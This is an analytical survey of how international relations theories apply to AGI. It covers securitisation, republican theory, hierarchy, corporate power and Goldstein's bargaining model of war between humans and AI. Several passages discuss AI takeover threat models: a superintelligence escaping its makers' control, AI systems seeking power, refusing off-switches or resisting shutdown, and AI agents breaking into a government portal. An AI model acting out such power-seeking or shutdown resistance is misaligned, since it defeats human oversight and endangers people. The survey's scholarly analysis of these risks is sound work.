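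Timing makes it hard for international institutions to regulate technology. In his theory of how states regulate technology together, Florian Rabitz argues that robust cooperation is very hard when a technology is new, because states are uncertain about it and differ widely in what they can do with it. These obstacles shrink with time, but industries and habits form around the technology and make ambitious rules harder to adopt. If AI goes from novelty to superintelligence in a few years, governments may have hardly any time when they understand it well enough to agree on rules and can still change its course.

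Summits and joint statements are weak evidence for liberal theories, because a government can take part in them without giving anything up. The agreement between the United States and China on an incident channel is slightly stronger evidence, although neither side has yet had to report anything embarrassing through it. The evidence would be much stronger if a country kept to a limit when it could have gained by breaking it. If countries broke off profitable trade in AI as soon as it seemed to help a rival, that would count heavily against liberal theories.

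### Constructivism and the making of a threat

Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. The weapons are much the same, so the difference must come from what Americans believe about the two countries. Constructivists think such beliefs grow out of history, habit and argument, and can change. Nina Tannenwald applied this to nuclear weapons, arguing that a taboo against their use developed after 1945 and made American leaders less willing to consider using them in the 1991 Gulf War than in the Korean War.

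Securitisation theory describes how an argument can turn an issue into a threat. An official or expert declares that something endangers the survival of, say, the nation, and that ordinary politics cannot deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would otherwise resist. The congressional commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 made this kind of argument, but Congress did not create the programme. Audiences accepted the case for chip controls more readily.

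In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) uses the theory to separate two kinds of AGI. "Low" AGI means commercial products that answer to customers, regulators and shareholders, while "high" AGI means secret systems that states develop for intelligence and war. The terms come from an old distinction between the "high politics" of survival and the "low politics" of trade and technical cooperation. Max adds an idea from psychology, that people think about distant things in abstract terms and about familiar things in concrete ones. An engineer who uses a Chinese model every day knows its faults and its uses. A defence official who has only read about China's secret programmes is freer to imagine the worst, because they have little experience that could contradict it.

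Max therefore expects the struggle over AGI to be largely about the boundary between the high and low categories. Governments may try to move commercial technology into the high category, as the United States did with advanced chips. Companies, scientists and countries that profit from trade may try to keep it in the low one. Some states may also keep the boundary blurred so that their armed forces can benefit from commercial research and supplies. Attempts to securitise AI are more likely to succeed if its abilities become plainly dangerous, if governments can classify the information, and if relations are already bad. Max predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which rivals keep cooperating on commercial AI while competing without restraint over military AI.

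The evidence for this prediction is weaker than it looks. Max relies on Tom Casier's 2020 study of the European Union and Russia, which still traded energy and exchanged students six years into a serious political crisis. Max calls this a stable equilibrium. But Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and the EU then cut its imports of Russian gas by more than half. Their cooperation in low politics did not survive a large war, and a race for superintelligence might put such cooperation under similar strain.

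The two kinds of AGI may also be harder to separate than Max suggests. Max expects state systems to have their own architecture, more predictable and more closed than that of commercial ones. But in 2026 the Pentagon was fighting with Anthropic over the terms on which it could use a commercial model, so state and commercial users were sharing a single product. Max would have good evidence if the most capable military systems came to differ from commercial ones in design. If armed forces kept using adapted commercial systems, the two kinds would differ in who uses them and why, but not in design.

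### Whose security?

Declaring AGI a matter of national security does not settle whether it also becomes a matter of international security. The two can conflict because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less secure. Treating every advance in AI as a national threat can also start the very race a state hopes to win. Critics of this approach would rather focus on particular dangers, such as powerful models that anyone can download or AI in nuclear command systems, than treat AI progress itself as a threat.

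Brands argues the opposite in *Geopolitics of AI*, writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". The best argument for this is that equality is also dangerous, because two evenly matched states may each think they could win a war. A clear leader can deter challengers, protect its allies and perhaps be careful without losing its lead. Rules for AI would also need someone to enforce them, and for now no country is in a better position to do that than the United States.

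That argument requires the lead to last. In the same volume, Mark Leonard predicts that AI will become a commodity, "erasing any first-mover advantage", and Alnajar points out that Brands's own conclusion says first movers are "eventually overtaken". A temporary American lead could still be useful if the United States used it to set up arrangements that would outlast it. But if everyone expects the lead to end, the United States also has a reason to exploit it while it can, and Schneider's finding about overconfidence suggests that leaders who feel sure of winning are dangerous too. Alnajar notes that the book has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributor, and people in those countries would be the most likely to ask whose stability American advantage protects.

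A government can instead try to persuade everyone that a technology threatens humanity as a whole, which scholars call macrosecuritisation. Building on the work of Nathan Sears, Matthew Rendall studied why this failed with nuclear weapons. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the research, he argues that people disagreed about the danger when it was easiest to act on. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy after 1945, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances depended on the bomb, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

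Rendall also explains why people tolerated nuclear weapons once they existed. Deterrence seems to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the resulting war would be far worse. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, it would be about 4% over a four-year presidential term and 63% over a century. A leader who relies on deterrence therefore enjoys most of the benefit, while most of the risk falls on later generations and other countries. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed remote and they felt they could do nothing about it.

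Many people think the risk from superintelligence differs from that of nuclear weapons because it would end once somebody built a system that reliably did what people wanted. Rendall doubts this, because solving the problem may be long and messy, and a solution may not last. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons, and each new model would seem worth the risk to the people who profit from it. The nuclear history he describes counts against the hope that governments will act on a danger to all humanity because it is serious. But it is a single case, and companies and states do not yet depend on AI as heavily as they later did on nuclear weapons.

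### Republican theory

Realists worry mainly about the absence of government between states, while constitutional lawyers worry mainly about the abuse of government within them. Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* treats these as one problem, because people are unsafe both when nobody can prevent others from attacking them and when a ruler can do what he likes. Republics try to avoid both dangers by making centres of power restrain one another. Deudney's main example is the early United States, whose founders wanted to avoid having either thirteen rival armies or a king. In a review, Inoguchi (2008) places the book within a revival of classical political theory.

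In his theory, technology determines how far such restraints must extend. When armies moved on foot, distant countries could safely ignore each other. Nuclear missiles made anarchy unsafe even between countries on opposite sides of the world. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this reasoning to superintelligence in a 2024 essay, writing that it would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Such power would be dangerous whether held by a foreign state, a president, a company or the system itself, so protecting people from one of these by strengthening another would not make them safe.

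*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state is already organised to concentrate power and faces no political consequences for doing so. A democracy that put its AI under central control would compete where China has the advantage and give up the variety that China cannot copy.

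Checks and balances work only if those who do the checking have enough power. A court can restrain a president because soldiers and officials will obey it, but a superintelligence that had replaced them would have no such reason to yield to the court. Spreading powerful AI among many holders restores some balance but makes it more likely that one of them is reckless, and the Bulletin essay itself accepts that nobody should give a stranger the ability to make a pathogen. Republican theory identifies what is wrong with a national AI race better than it explains how to get out of one. The theory would look mistaken if a government concentrated advanced AI in a few hands, became safer from its rivals, and kept every limit on its own power. The clearest evidence for it would be a leader who used a foreign threat to justify secret and exclusive control of AI, then turned that control on opponents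 at home.

### From anarchy to hierarchy

Waltz based his theory on the difference between anarchy and hierarchy, in which somebody commands and others obey. He thought anarchy lasts because states balance against whoever becomes too strong. Suppose one country has 30% of the world's military strength and all the others together have 70%. If AGI doubles the leader's strength, the others still outweigh it 70 to 60 and can hold it back if they unite. If AGI triples the leader's strength, it outweighs all the others combined, 90 to 70. In practice the others would rarely all unite, so balancing could fail after a smaller gain. Nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them.

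Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, say that a decisive advantage in superintelligence could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. Most theories of international relations would then have much less to explain. The important questions would be the ones people ask about governments: whether the ruler is just, what limits it accepts and whether anyone can remove it. The superintelligence might itself be the ruler if it escaped its makers' control.

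A milder hierarchy could arise without conquest. Tom Davidson, whose work on AI-enabled coups is discussed earlier, thinks the United States may come to control nearly all of the most powerful AI systems. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, he says that access to these systems could become as essential to a country's security as access to its most talented people is today. If Washington could withdraw that access whenever it disapproved of a country's policies, the country would remain formally sovereign but would have to think carefully before disagreeing with the United States.

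This milder form needs less new theory than it may seem to, since strong states have always had clients. The full version depends on a decisive advantage, and there are good reasons to doubt that AGI would provide one. One reason, which Rendall and colleagues cite from Paul Scharre's chapter in the Brands volume, is that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Other powers' behavior would be a useful early sign. If they respond to an American lead by pooling chips, money and researchers, balancing still works. If they compete for places in the American system because they see no alternative, hierarchy is closer.

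### When companies hold the power

Most theories of international relations assume that states control the means of violence. A frontier AI company has no army or territory, but it decides what its models will do, who may use them and what to tell the government about them. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of power that governments and corporations can gain from AI. Instrumental power gets others to do something, and a company uses it when it withdraws a model from an army. Structural power sets the conditions in which others act, and a company has it when everyone needs its chips. Discursive power shapes how others think and talk, and a company has it when it persuades politicians that they are in a race with China. Each kind can operate over violence, markets and rights.

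The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes two kinds of "AI dictatorship". In the first, a company becomes so dominant that nobody can regulate, compete with or resist it. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worried in a 2017 email that controlling the company that controlled AGI could let Elon Musk become a dictator "if he chose to". In the second, a government uses AI to watch and predict its people so well that opposition becomes impossible. A state strong enough to prevent the first kind might be able to bring about the second, so the two call for opposite remedies.

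For now, states have more power than AI companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that although companies and other groups take part in global talks on AI, states still set the agenda and decide what is agreed and how to carry it out. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government could punish the company, whose main recourse was that government's own courts. Companies also depend on states for electricity permits, export licences and protection from spies.

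Realists can treat a laboratory as a national resource, like an arms manufacturer, as long as the government can find out what it has and make it obey. The first condition is harder to meet, as Australia learned when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal. State-centred theories would be seriously weakened if a company defied its own government on a question of war and suffered no lasting harm, or if foreign governments began to negotiate with the company because its government could not speak for it.

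### When the systems are actors

As Rendall and colleagues point out, arguments that advanced AI will seek power have a lot in common with realism. Waltz could predict that a state would look after its own security without knowing what else it wanted, because a destroyed state cannot pursue any goal. The argument about AI is similarly that survival and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. Competition could strengthen this tendency, since systems that do not accumulate power may lose influence to those that do. The result could be a security dilemma between people and AI. If people feared that AI would soon become too strong to stop, and AI expected people to shut it down, each could have a reason to act first even if both would rather cooperate.

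Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. Such systems could fight without having a state. They might begin with something like a strike by a company's AI workers, then pool money, protect one another and enforce common decisions. Or they might fight a civil war inside an existing country. Most disputes end in a bargain, so Goldstein asks what could prevent one, and finds the usual causes of war in an unusually severe form.

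Humans and AI systems would both struggle to judge who would win a war between them. There has never been such a war, test scores are a poor measure of fighting ability, and a biological weapon that is deadly to people does nothing to software. Many people might also refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. The balance of power would keep shifting towards AI as it improved, and concessions on the obvious subjects for negotiation would also shift it. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let it improve itself. Fearon found the same difficulty with strategic territory, which is hard to divide because whoever gets it can use it to take more.

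If a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint. But with these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Human enemies have built up such expectations around things they share, such as borders, cities, prisoners and civilians. Thomas Schelling called these focal points. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and so no obvious place for both sides to stop.

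To address these problems, Goldstein proposes measuring AI's abilities better, capping their growth, and designing systems that analyse information as people do. More controversially, he suggests giving AI systems physical territory, so that they and humans have more in common and can find focal points, or letting them take part in democratic politics. These last two proposals would give power to the systems he is worried about, which is a large risk to take before anyone knows whether those systems would fight.

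Two other works are less pessimistic about bargaining. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* argues that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't make, though mainly to one another. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* uses a simple economic model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence would often leave people alive and productive. People could flee the worst of several competing superintelligences, while a single one would have the same interest in a flourishing population that a secure autocrat has in a good tax base. This argument depends on human work remaining worth taxing, but a superintelligence with enough robots might get more from the land and electricity people use than from anything they produce.

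Goldstein says that his analysis stops applying if AI becomes vastly stronger than people, because it would then have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. The analysis covers a period in which neither side can ignore the other, and nobody knows whether that would last for decades or weeks. It also assumes that AI systems have lasting goals of their own and can act together. The breaches of 2026 do not show this, since those agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks they were given. The case for treating AI systems as actors would be much stronger if they gathered resources or resisted shutdown when nothing in their task rewarded it, and helped one another to do so.

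### Does theory need revising?

Many scholars would say that AGI leaves theories of international relations intact. The steam engine, the telegraph and the atomic bomb each changed how states fought, but anarchy persisted and states still had to protect themselves. On this view, AGI changes only the values that go into a theory, such as the cost of war, the speed of a power shift or the ease of attack. The earlier debates give this view some support. Fearon's 1995 account of war, written without AI in mind, still explains why a government might attack a rival's data centres and why it probably would not. Alexopoulos goes further in a university thesis, concluding that AI confirms realism because its secrecy and its mixture of civilian and military uses worsen the security dilemma. However, Jervis's theory predicts the same effect, so that effect does not favour offensive realism.

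In *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, Bode reviews international relations research on AI and finds that much of it uses well-established concepts to study the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Newer work extends those concepts by rethinking what technology is, looking beyond the arms race and asking who the relevant actors are. The review shows that scholars have found the established concepts useful. It is weaker evidence that those concepts would work for AGI because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, the discipline has overwhelmingly studied narrow AI, which has no prospect of ruling people.

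At the other extreme, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), published by the US Marine Corps University Press, predicts an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought" within a decade and proposes a new philosophy of war in response. A new philosophy seems premature while strategists can still use Jervis's two questions to explain most of their worries about data centres. There is a good case for keeping existing theory as long as AGI remains a tool, its owners remain answerable to states, and no state can disarm the rest. Any of these conditions could fail on its own. For example, a company could escape its government's control while the world remained anarchic, and realists would then have to decide how to account for a power with no territory to defend.
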